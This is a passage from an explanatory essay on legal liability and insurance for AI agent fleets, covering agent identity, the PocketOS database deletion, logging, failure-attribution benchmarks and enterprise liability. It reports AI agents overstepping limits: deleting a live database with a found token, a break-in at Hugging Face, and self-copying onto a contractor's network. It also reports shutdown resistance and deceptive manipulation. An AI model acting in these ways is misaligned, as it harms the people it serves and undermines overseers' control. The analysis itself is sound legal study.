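Their example of the thin problem is fictional and set in 2030. A householder lets Claude improve the home internet connection, and Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs record an agent that gave its name as a particular build of Claude, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents stopped running months ago. The name proves little, because an agent can give a false one. People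 who might be liable for an agent also have a reason to make it hard to trace.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the thick problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and Anna may even confess to protect Betty. Because the twins' goals differ between the two cases, the law has to treat them as two agents in the first and as one agent in the second.

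It is hard to tell which case describes a fleet. If forty copies at the insurer all pursue the same goal of closing files quickly, shutting one down may be like punishing Anna. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models that the computer they were running on held their only copy. Models that already resisted being shut down then resisted more, which suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own. The evidence is thin because the models may simply have reacted to more dramatic wording.

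Copying can also leave two agents with the same past and an equal claim to be the original. An agent can split its task among helpers that may or may not share its goal. A vendor can replace the model, the instructions and the memory one at a time, until nothing is left of the agent that made the mistake. A copy that has stopped running can't explain itself or suffer a penalty.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that it can be easy to identify the company behind a harm even when it is unclear what counts as one agent. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack, and that about 700 of them carried it out. OpenAI was running them all, but nobody knows whether to count them as one agent, 700 or 1,200.

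Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both kinds of identity because even careful owners can't foresee everything their agents will do. To supply both, they propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI agents would run. Penalizing people requires only thin identity, but even that takes more than finding the owner.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts, so outsiders can follow most of what happened.

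In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

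| Link in the chain | Who made the choice | Who could have stopped the harm there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has written rules against destructive commands | PocketOS and Cursor | Cursor, by blocking such commands in software |
| A token sits in a file that the agent can read | PocketOS | PocketOS, by storing it elsewhere |
| The token gives access to the whole account | Crane, who created it, and Railway, which designed the process | Either of them |
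| The agent uses the token to delete a volume | No person | A person who had to approve the command |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Railway | Railway, by adding a delay |
| The backups disappear along with the volume | Railway | Railway, or PocketOS by keeping its own copy |

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, writes that Railway did not warn that it could also delete data and offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make clear which one to choose. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through the route the agent used. Railway recovered the data from its own systems and extended the delay to that route, as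 a notice from Railway (2026) confirms.

Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists both PocketOS and Crane personally as deployers.

Everyone knew almost immediately whose agent it was, but they still disagreed about who was at fault. If a junior engineer had used a password from an unrelated file to delete the live database, PocketOS could have dismissed the engineer, whatever it thought of Railway's tokens. In the agent's case, the only step that no person chose was the one where an employee would have had most reason to stop and ask.

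Crane also published what the post calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. The confession is much weaker evidence than the record of the command and the token, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the action. The rule it quoted was also about "git commands", which manage versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. An explanation before the deletion would have been more useful, because a person could have acted on it. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, want developers to build agents that explain their actions before taking them.

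### What identifiers, logs and registries can prove

Railway's system accepted the deletion because the request carried a valid token. Abdelwahab writes that the system treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automated script. The token identified the account but not whether a person or an agent had sent the request, or for what task.

An agent identifier would add that information. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about that system. If the identifier uses a secret key, it can show that a request came from something holding the key, but not that nobody had copied the key or that the agent was doing what its owner wanted. Arbel and colleagues class the scheme as a solution to the thin problem only.

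In a concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly suggested that companies treat their internal agents as identifiable entities instead of "anonymous automation running under shared credentials", according to Biometric Update. If PocketOS had given its agent its own staging-only credentials and kept other tokens out of its reach, Railway could have refused the deletion.

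Logs have to show what the agent did with its access. Suppose the insurer's log for the house-fire claim says that a copy of the agent started at 9:14, opened three of four documents and rejected the claim. A digital signature lets outsiders check that the insurer signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If each entry also contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, removing an entry from the middle breaks the sequence. But the insurer holds the signing key, so it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again undetected unless an outsider already has a copy of the latest code. A signature also doesn't prove that an entry was true or that the software recorded everything.

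If a log records only what each agent wrote, an investigator can't tell whether an agent misread a document or received the wrong one. TraceElephant, one of the collections of failed runs used in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), also records what the agent saw at each step.

To trace the harm to a person, the insurer needs a record of who changed the fleet's instructions and permissions. Software teams often keep one already. It might show that an engineer removed the rule requiring agents to open every document, and that a manager approved the change the same day. The insurer could then question both of them, though the record would not show whether they acted carelessly or followed an executive's instructions.

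A registry connects an agent's identifier to a company that outsiders can contact or sue. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would create one for agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove any that broke the rules. NIST would identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity, registration and actions, and for letting users grant and withdraw limited permission. The bill was pending in a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it.

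The June discussion draft of the bill would also require an agent to record its actions in real time and give the records to its user, according to the summary in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The agent could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent, which would make chains of agents easier to follow. But the user could tell the agent to delete the records, so someone whom the agent harmed could find that none exist.

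The bill would probably not have covered PocketOS's coding agent, and it would not cover the insurer's fleet, because neither acts for a consumer. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and so appear to be the user. The bill also doesn't determine who pays when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorised.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September, comes closer to the insurer's case. It would have NIST write standards for finding and tracking every agent in an organisation, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer. But Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and that the pressure to comply would fall mainly on companies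 bidding for federal contracts.

### How well software finds the faulty step

A complete log may be too long for anyone to read, so researchers have tested whether AI can find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failed run, the AI has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed.

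In one run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*, but another left the film out when it compared the rankings. Three steps later, the system answered five instead of six. The comparison was the decisive step, although the mistake became visible later, in the answer.

The simplest method is to give a model the whole log and ask which agent and step were at fault. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a recent model, GLM-5.2, on the benchmark's 184 runs. The model named the right agent in 62.5% of runs but the right step in only 17.9%. The paper's own method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. With the same model, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%.

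DeFA improves on the simple method mostly by finding the exact step more often. If any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct, the simple method scores 68.5% and DeFA 71.7%. Either might be good enough for an engineer looking for a bug, but a court may need the exact step, because the one before it could belong to another company's agent.

Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Researchers built it by replaying successful runs up to a certain point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that failed as a result, so they know which agent and step to blame. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs, and named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs used to test that ability.

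The step score is somewhat inflated because it includes runs with only one agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded such runs from its own tests because performance on them is "nearly saturated". Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. DeFA identified the type of error, such as an invented fact or a badly formed command, in at most 41% of runs. The type matters for liability because different people may be responsible for different types of error.

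These tools are accurate enough to guide an investigator, but attaching penalties to their answers automatically would be risky. Suppose four teams at the insurer each manage one kind of agent, and a team loses $10,000 of its bonus whenever the tool identifies its agent as the cause of a loss. If the tool is right 72.3% of the time, a team that prevents a loss its agent would have caused saves $7,230 on average. The insurer could restore the full $10,000 incentive by raising the penalty to about $13,800. But if the tool's mistakes were spread evenly across the other three teams, each would then lose about $1,300 on average whenever another team's agent caused a loss. Having a person check the tool's answers before the insurer applies a penalty would help.

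Some failures also have more than one cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that benchmarks with a single right answer make models look worse than they are by marking other reasonable answers wrong. At PocketOS, a narrower token, a delay or a required approval would each have prevented the harm. Applying the benchmark's rule to the whole chain would put the blame on the earliest mistake, which someone made before the agent started its task, but a court would have no particular reason to choose that one.

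### Whether human and AI contributions can be separated

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way for courts to infer human fault from an agent's behaviour. A court would treat the goals the AI system pursued as evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the people and companies.

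In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the agents can be sued. The user can say that the request was innocent and that they couldn't supervise the copying, while the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses. Under the proposal, a court could ask whether the developer had built in any check on copyrighted material, and whether the user had switched it off.

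The graph would also suit PocketOS, where it would look much like the table above. But a judge would still have to decide how much each link counts. Using the system's predictions as evidence of foresight is risky, because a model may be able to predict a harm that no one at the company using it had thought of.

About two weeks earlier, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) had stressed how often tracing fails. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, they argue that an agent's behaviour is partly random, changes as the user interacts with it and adapts to new situations. When an agent researches and writes a report, for example, the user sets the topic, but the agent chooses and weighs the sources and may even shift the focus. It can then be practically impossible to tell which parts came from the human and which from the AI, a problem they call "unmappability".

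Where reasonable record-keeping can't separate the contributions to a harm, the earlier article would have the law treat them as equivalent. In tort, businesses would pay under strict or no-fault rules, and victims would not have to prove whose contribution caused the harm. The two articles are less opposed than they seem, because Mukherjee and Chang present *Operational Agency* as a more conservative path that the earlier article had identified. A court could try to trace the fault before falling back on strict liability.

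It seems harder to trace why an agent did something than to trace who gave it the access to do it. Nobody can say how much of the decision to delete PocketOS's volume came from the wording of the task, Cursor's instructions or Claude's training. But Crane created the token, and Railway chose to let that route delete data without a delay. Those choices were theirs, however unpredictable the agent was. The insurer could likewise find out who let its fleet reject large claims without review, even if it never learned why one copy misread a clause.

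Falling back on strict liability could also affect which records people keep. A company that pays for every error still wants to know what caused it, so it can prevent the next one. But the managers whose choices the records would expose may prefer that nobody can find out what went wrong.

### Auditing a fleet

Good logs can make a fleet easier to audit than a department of people, because a search could list every claim that an agent rejected without opening all the documents.

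The insurer could then test whether the omission mattered by rerunning the claim with and without the missing document. Some of the failure-attribution tools described by Deng and colleagues also use reruns. If the fleet rejected the house-fire claim in 90 of 100 reruns without the document and in 5 of 100 with it, the omission almost certainly explains the rejection. The insurer could not test a human handler's decision this way. However, the test requires the same model, instructions and data, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time the family complains.

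The family can't run either check without the logs. A US court can order the insurer to hand over relevant records, and can penalise it for destroying them once it expects a lawsuit. The court usually can't penalise the insurer for failing to create a record that no law required. If the insurer routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and the family finds a lawyer in the third month, the logs may already be gone. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover logging in their contracts with agent vendors. That would help the insurer in a dispute with its vendor, but it would not give the family a right to see any records.

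A legislature could require deployers to keep logs until the deadline for claimants to sue has passed, and to disclose them to claimants and regulators. It could also let courts presume that a missing required log would have supported the claimant, much as the EU's product liability rules let courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. In many cases, deleting the logs would then cost the insurer more than keeping them. The main drawback is privacy. The logs would contain years of claimants' medical and financial details, so the law would also have to limit who could read them.

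## Enterprise liability as a replacement for individual penalties

Enterprise liability is the principle that a business should pay for the harms its activity characteristically causes, whether or not anyone in it was at fault. Its appeal is that when an insurer's fleet of AI agents wrongly rejects a family's valid claim, the insurer has to pay and the family doesn't need to find out which engineer was careless. Outsiders stop trying to penalise individuals and leave the company to work out how to prevent the next loss.

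### Origins in workers' compensation

*The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (Keating, 2001) traces enterprise liability to the workers' compensation laws that England and US states passed around the start of the twentieth century. These laws made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. In 1923 the legal scholar Young B. Smith argued that the same reasoning justified making employers pay when their workers injured strangers. Some accidents are inevitable in any industry. An injured person can't pass the cost on, but an employer can insure against it and raise its prices slightly.

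As Keating summarises the theory, an activity should bear the cost of its characteristic accidents, and the people who benefit from it should share that cost. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 customers and tests its fleet as well as anyone could, but one $100,000 error a year still gets through. Under enterprise liability, each customer pays about $1 a year to cover the error, whereas a rule based on fault leaves one family with the whole loss.

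The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed an economic version of the argument for enterprise liability in 1961. If a business doesn't pay for its accidents, its prices are too low and people buy too much of what it sells. *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* (Geistfeld 2024) explains that Calabresi distinguished this effect from the spreading of losses and from the fairness of who ends up paying. Keating's *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* makes the case from fairness, so some supporters would want the rule even if it prevented no accidents.

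The theory also offers a way to decide which of an agent's acts a company should answer for. Chauffeurs often make short detours on their own errands, and Smith thought the employer should pay for accidents on these detours because anyone who employs chauffeurs can expect them. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship opened valves that flooded a drydock. The sailor was not trying to help the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because such accidents were characteristic of its activity.

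A court could apply this test to an AI agent without deciding what the agent intended. If agents under pressure to close files sometimes invent documents, a forged inspector's report is a characteristic risk of running a fleet of claims agents.

### Treating the fleet like employees

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes making companies strictly liable for their AI agents, by analogy with an employer's liability for its employees. Lior calls AI agents "judgment-proof", meaning they can't pay damages, so the only useful defendant is the person or company that controls them. A company that always pays for the harm its agents cause has a reason to choose them carefully, monitor them, and use them less where they do more harm than good.

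In Lior's version, the company is primarily rather than vicariously liable, because the agent can't be liable itself. This avoids current doctrine's requirement that an employee commit a tort. If the insurer chose the standards its agents apply, Lior would probably treat it as the only responsible party. If the vendor built those standards in, the insurer and vendor might share responsibility.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) supports the same analogy because a company that could blame its AI for mistakes would have another reason to replace its employees. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would also attribute AI conduct to the humans and companies behind it, but they argue that existing doctrines already do this.

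A weak point in Lior's analogy is the claim that an AI agent can never act outside the scope of its work, because it has a single purpose and is excessively loyal. That claim is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The characteristic-risk test would support the same result without assuming that agents are loyal.

An exact copy of the employment rule would also be less strict than Lior wants. Keating points out that employers still mostly pay only when an employee was at fault. Suppose a neighbour sends the insurer a forged letter so convincing that any careful handler would have believed it, and the fleet rejects the family's claim because of it. The insurer would owe what the policy covers under either rule, but it would owe the family's further losses only under full strict liability.

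Even under full strict liability, a court would still have to decide whether the insurer's decision was wrong, though not whether anyone had been careless in making it. A claimant's loss alone would not make the insurer liable, since rejecting a fraudulent claim also costs the claimant money.

### One test for 200 caseloads

After paying for a loss, the insurer can decide whether and how to prevent another. It might rewrite an instruction, send large claims to a person, change vendors, or accept occasional losses because preventing them would cost more. It knows more about these options than a court does, and it can apply one correction to every copy of the agent.

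In 2021, Amazon's Alexa assistant told a child to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that Amazon quickly released an update to block similar answers. It did so after public outrage, which shows that public pressure can make a company fix a flaw without a court judgment. That pressure may be missing for errors that rarely make the news, such as a wrongly rejected insurance claim.

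Suppose the fleet's agents sometimes skip documents that arrive as scanned images, and this flaw causes all of the fleet's expected harm, $200,000 a year. Testing that finds and removes the flaw costs $30,000 a year. An insurer that always pays for its errors will buy the tests, because they save it a net $170,000 a year.

Now suppose the insurer pays for only one loss in ten, because most claimants give up or can't prove their case. Its expected bill falls to $20,000, which is less than the $30,000 the tests cost, so it doesn't test, and customers lose $200,000 a year as a result. The insurer would save money by testing only if it paid for more than 15% of losses.

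A court can restore the incentive by raising damages in the cases that succeed. *Deterrence and Damages* describes the "multiplier principle", under which the ideal penalty is the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. If that chance is 10%, the insurer should pay ten times the harm, or $1 million for each $100,000 loss that reaches judgment. With two losses a year, it would pay about once every five years, and its expected annual bill would again be $200,000. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that the possibility of escaping liability is ordinarily the only reason deterrence requires punitive damages.

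A smaller multiplier would be enough to make the insurer buy the $30,000 tests, but a court usually won't know what prevention costs. If the flaw were harder to find and the tests cost $120,000, they would still be worthwhile, but doubling the damages would not make the insurer buy them.

| Damages for a $100,000 loss | Expected yearly bill if the insurer pays one time in ten | Buys $30,000 tests? | Buys $120,000 tests? |
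|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20,000 | No | No |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| $1,000,000 | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |

US courts could not simply adopt this formula. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which will be hard to show if nobody knew about the flaw. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. A total award of ten times the harm would only just meet this guideline, since the punitive damages would be nine times the compensation. The Court also suggested a lower ratio when the compensation is already large.

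The court also has to estimate how often the insurer escapes liability. If it multiplies damages by ten but the insurer actually pays 30% of the time, the insurer's expected bill is $600,000 a year for $200,000 of harm. The insurer would then be willing to spend up to $600,000 to prevent that harm, or might stop using agents for work they do well.

### Whether claimants should have to prove carelessness

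In principle, negligence law can also lead the insurer to pay for testing. Under the Learned Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Skipping a $30,000 test that would prevent $200,000 of expected harm is therefore negligent. If the insurer expects courts to discover the negligence, it will buy the test.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI agents are similar enough to traditional products that tort law can handle them with targeted changes, and calls discussion of vicarious liability for them misplaced. Herbosch's December 2025 article in Lawfare, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, makes the same case for a wider audience. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice. If better treatment might have saved a patient, some courts award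 the full loss multiplied by the chance that the doctor's mistake caused it. By the same method, a family that lost $100,000 would receive $40,000 if proper testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing the loss.

But Herbosch also wants to change current law. In the Lawfare article, Herbosch concedes that the complexity of AI agents makes negligence and causation difficult for victims to prove, which weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Herbosch would make developers strictly liable in most cases, partly by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Companies that use agents would remain liable only for negligence, but courts would judge well-informed companies so strictly that the result would approach strict liability. An insurer that replaces its whole claims department has presumably studied the risks, so in this case Herbosch's position is fairly close to Lior's.

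The law professor Gabriel Weil is more pessimistic about negligence. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article, explains that a claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that deciding not to build or deploy the AI system doesn't count as one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a road accident, where a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car.

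The choice between negligence and strict liability matters when a company is deciding how much work to give its agents. Suppose an insurer could save $50,000 a year in wages by moving its most complex claims from people to the fleet, but the fleet would cause $80,000 more in expected losses however carefully the insurer tested it. Under a negligence rule, the insurer makes the move, because it has taken every reasonable precaution and its customers bear the losses. Under strict liability, it keeps the people because it would have to pay for the losses itself. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell, makes the general point that someone who doesn't bear the losses from an activity will do too much of it.

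Herbosch's partial answer is that a court deciding whether a developer could have designed a product more safely should consider whether the safer design was to use no AI, particularly if people already did the job. A court that applied this test to the complex claims would conclude that the insurer should have kept its staff. But the test is part of product liability law, so a legislature or court would have to extend it to companies that only use the agents.

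Strict liability seems the better rule when an insurer uses a fleet of AI agents to process claims. The insurer has the logs and knows which tests it decided not to buy, while a family whose claim was rejected has only the rejection letter. A negligence rule is more attractive when victims can also prevent accidents, because it gives them a reason to be careful, but a family can do little to stop an agent from skipping a document they have already sent.

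### Harms too large to pay for

Weil mainly worries about the developers of the most advanced models, whose systems might cause a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times worse costs the developer nothing more. If the disaster destroys the legal system, nobody can sue.

Weil's first proposal would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so developers would pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The doctrine applies to uncommon activities with a "highly significant risk of physical harm", so it would not cover a claims fleet that causes only financial losses.

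Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses. In one example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. They can sue for their injuries. But the incident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people, and a more capable system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Weil would make the developer pay for that risk as well, because it might be unable to pay once the worse harm had happened.

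Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm, and a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could charge $1 billion for each near miss, which the developer could pay. If there are only ten, the charge would have to be $100 billion, ten times what the developer and its insurers could pay, so the developer would still not bear most of the risk. Weil accepts this limit and says regulators may need to approve systems in advance if near misses turn out to be rare.

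There is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, and Weil thinks legislation is more likely than courts to introduce such damages. Courts would also have to use a single smaller incident to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts can't currently do with much precision. A developer might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe any less likely.

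Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. This is persuasive for ordinary harms, but the trillion-dollar example depends on near misses that nobody can guarantee will happen.

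Critics also worry that so much liability would stop companies from releasing useful systems. Weil replies that a developer will hold a system back only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, and that society should want it held back in that case. This assumes that the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits, but Herbosch points out that they may not. Herbosch's example is an early self-driving car, which may be a poor purchase for its owner but help make later cars safer for everyone. Herbosch would address this with subsidies or compulsory insurance. The objection has less force for the insurer's fleet, because most of the savings go to the insurer and its customers.

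### Small losses, small companies and departing managers

Suppose the fleet underpays 10,000 claims by $60 each. The insurer gains $600,000, and hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $60. If one claimant in a thousand sued, the multiplier principle would require damages of $60,000 for a $60 loss, which no court is likely to award.

Calabresi thought the law could reasonably ignore some small losses, such as those from minor nuisances, because collecting the money costs more than the better incentives are worth and the losses are already spread thinly. That reasoning is weaker for a fleet that made the same mistake 10,000 times, because a regulator or class-action plaintiffs could prove the mistake once and use the insurer's records to refund everyone.

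Enterprise liability also fails when the enterprise can't pay for the harm it causes. A contractor with $1 million in assets might run a claims fleet for other companies, with a 1% chance each year that its agents all misread the same clause and cause $20 million in losses. The expected harm is again $200,000 a year, but the contractor can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000. It won't spend $30,000 on testing even if every victim is certain to sue, and multiplying the damages wouldn't help because it couldn't pay them.

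Testing would be worth the money only if the contractor had more than $3 million in assets. A larger company could create the same problem on purpose by putting its fleet in a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers could require such companies to hold more capital, or make the companies that hire them liable too.

A rich company can still neglect testing if the person who decides doesn't bear the loss. Suppose a manager earns a $15,000 bonus for staying within budget and does so by cancelling the $30,000 tests. The first lawsuits might take two years to reach court, and by then the manager may work somewhere else. The insurer's owners bear an expected loss of $200,000 a year because of a badly designed bonus.

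Enterprise liability gives the owners a reason to fix this. They could, for example, hold back part of the manager's bonus for several years and cancel it if the fleet turns out to be faulty. The New England bankers took fewer risks when their own families' wealth was at stake, which suggests that this could work. But owners who plan to sell their shares soon, or who know little about AI, may not insist on it. This manager's carelessness can affect all 200 caseloads, while a human handler who skipped documents could affect only one.

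### Compared with penalties on handlers

When the insurer pays often enough, enterprise liability can work better for a fleet than for a department of people. Making 200 handlers careful took $300 of effort each, or $60,000 a year, and the insurer also had to monitor them. Testing the fleet costs $30,000, or $150 per caseload. The correction can also be more precise, because the insurer can change how its agents read scanned documents without changing the rest of their work, while dismissing a handler for skipping documents also loses the work that handler did well.

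Enterprise liability gives a weaker incentive to prevent rare mistakes that don't come from a common flaw. If an agent misreads one unusual receipt and costs a claimant $500, the insurer will pay if it has to and probably won't investigate. A manager who saw a human handler make the same mistake might have pointed it out, and the handler would have read the next receipt more carefully.

The comparison also depends on what share of losses the insurer pays for. If it pays for 20%, testing the fleet saves it $40,000, so it buys the $30,000 tests. It would not try to make human handlers careful, because that saves it money only if it pays for more than 30% of losses. If it pays for only 10%, it has no financial reason to test the fleet or make the handlers careful, though a regulator could still threaten the handlers' licences.

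## Insurance as a source of discipline

The contractor with $1 million in assets had no reason to spend $30,000 on testing its claims fleet, because it could never pay for most of a $20 million failure. Liability insurance could change that. An insurer that would have to pay the $20 million wants the contractor to run the tests, and it can refuse to sell cover until the contractor does. Insurance also makes the contractor pay sooner for skipping tests. The manager who cancelled them to earn a bonus might leave before the first lawsuits reached court, but a higher premium would appear in the next year's budget.

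The invented insurer would buy liability cover too, probably errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which pays for mistakes in professional services.

### What a carrier can check

| Tool | Example with the insurer's fleet | Level at which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before cover | The carrier asks what the agents can pay without approval | Company and fleet |
| Conditions | A person must review rejections above $50,000 | The fleet's set-up |
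| Exclusions | The policy doesn't pay for failures of the vendor's model | Type of loss |
| Deductible | The insurer pays the first $25,000 of each claim | Single loss, but the company pays |
| Price based on past losses | Two bad years raise the premium | Company |
| Tests and audits | An auditor runs the agents on old claims with known answers | Model version and instructions |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests questions for carriers to ask about AI agents, such as whether the agents recommend actions or carry them out, and what powers the person in charge of AI risk has. It also mentions a "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An insurer's claims agent that reads claimants' documents, searches the policy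 database and sends payments does all three. A strict carrier covering that insurer might require it to divide the work between agents or have a person approve the payments.

None of these tools checks individual decisions as a manager does when reviewing a handler's file. The carrier usually sees a file only after someone claims for a loss. A single mistake can trigger the deductible, but the insurer pays it, perhaps a year later, and has no handler to dismiss.

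Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). This would control individual actions, but only those the monitor recognises as bad. A $1 million payment for a broken window is easy to block, but a wrongly rejected claim may look much like a correctly rejected one. Blocking also doesn't penalise anyone, so it gives no one a reason to take care over the decisions it misses.

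*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to estimate losses from agents' observable behaviour and the setting in which they work. An insurer could use such estimates to charge a company more when its agents reject claims without opening every document. The premium would then reflect the fleet's behaviour more closely, but the company would still pay it.

### Why shared flaws cost more to insure

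Suppose each of 200 human handlers independently has a 1% chance per year of mishandling a caseload, which costs the insurer $100,000. The insurer's expected loss is $200,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $141,000. Losses exceed $600,000 in fewer than one year in 200.

Suppose instead that the fleet has one shared flaw, with a 1% chance each year of making all 200 caseloads fail together. The expected loss is still $200,000, but most years cost nothing and a bad year costs $20 million. The standard deviation rises to about $1.99 million, 14 times as high.

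This matters because a carrier has to hold capital for bad years, and its investors want a return on that capital. Suppose the carrier must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and each dollar it holds beyond the expected loss costs 8 cents a year. It needs an extra $400,000 for the handlers, which adds $32,000 to the premium, and an extra $19.8 million for the fleet, which adds about $1.58 million. Before expenses and profit, the premium rises from $232,000 to about $1.78 million, although the agents cause no more harm on average than the people did.

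A carrier with many customers can spread this risk only if those customers' fleets fail independently. The table shows the same calculation for a carrier that covers 100 identical insurers.

| Who handles the claims | Premium with one customer | Premium per customer with 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Human handlers | $232,000 | $203,000 |
| Fleets that each have their own flaw | $1.78 million | $248,000 |
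| Fleets that all share one flaw | $1.78 million | $1.78 million |

A large carrier can therefore cope fairly easily if one insurer's agents all fail together. It has a much bigger problem if all 100 fleets run on the same model and a flaw in that model costs $2 billion in one year. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. They add that each company offers several models, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider, which should help more with an outage than with an error nobody has noticed.

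The insurer can reduce the premium by limiting what it pays. With a $5 million limit, the premium for a fleet in the bottom row would fall to about $446,000, but the company running the fleet would bear the other $15 million of losses in a bad year. If the company can cover those losses, it still has a strong reason to test its agents, but otherwise some claimants will go unpaid.

Carriers can also exclude the shared risk altogether. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies do this for now by excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. The insurer would then be covered for mistakes caused by its own instructions, but not if the vendor's model misread a clause. Telling the two apart may require detailed logs and rerunning the claim on the model alone. Without that evidence, the exclusion would mostly lead to disputes.

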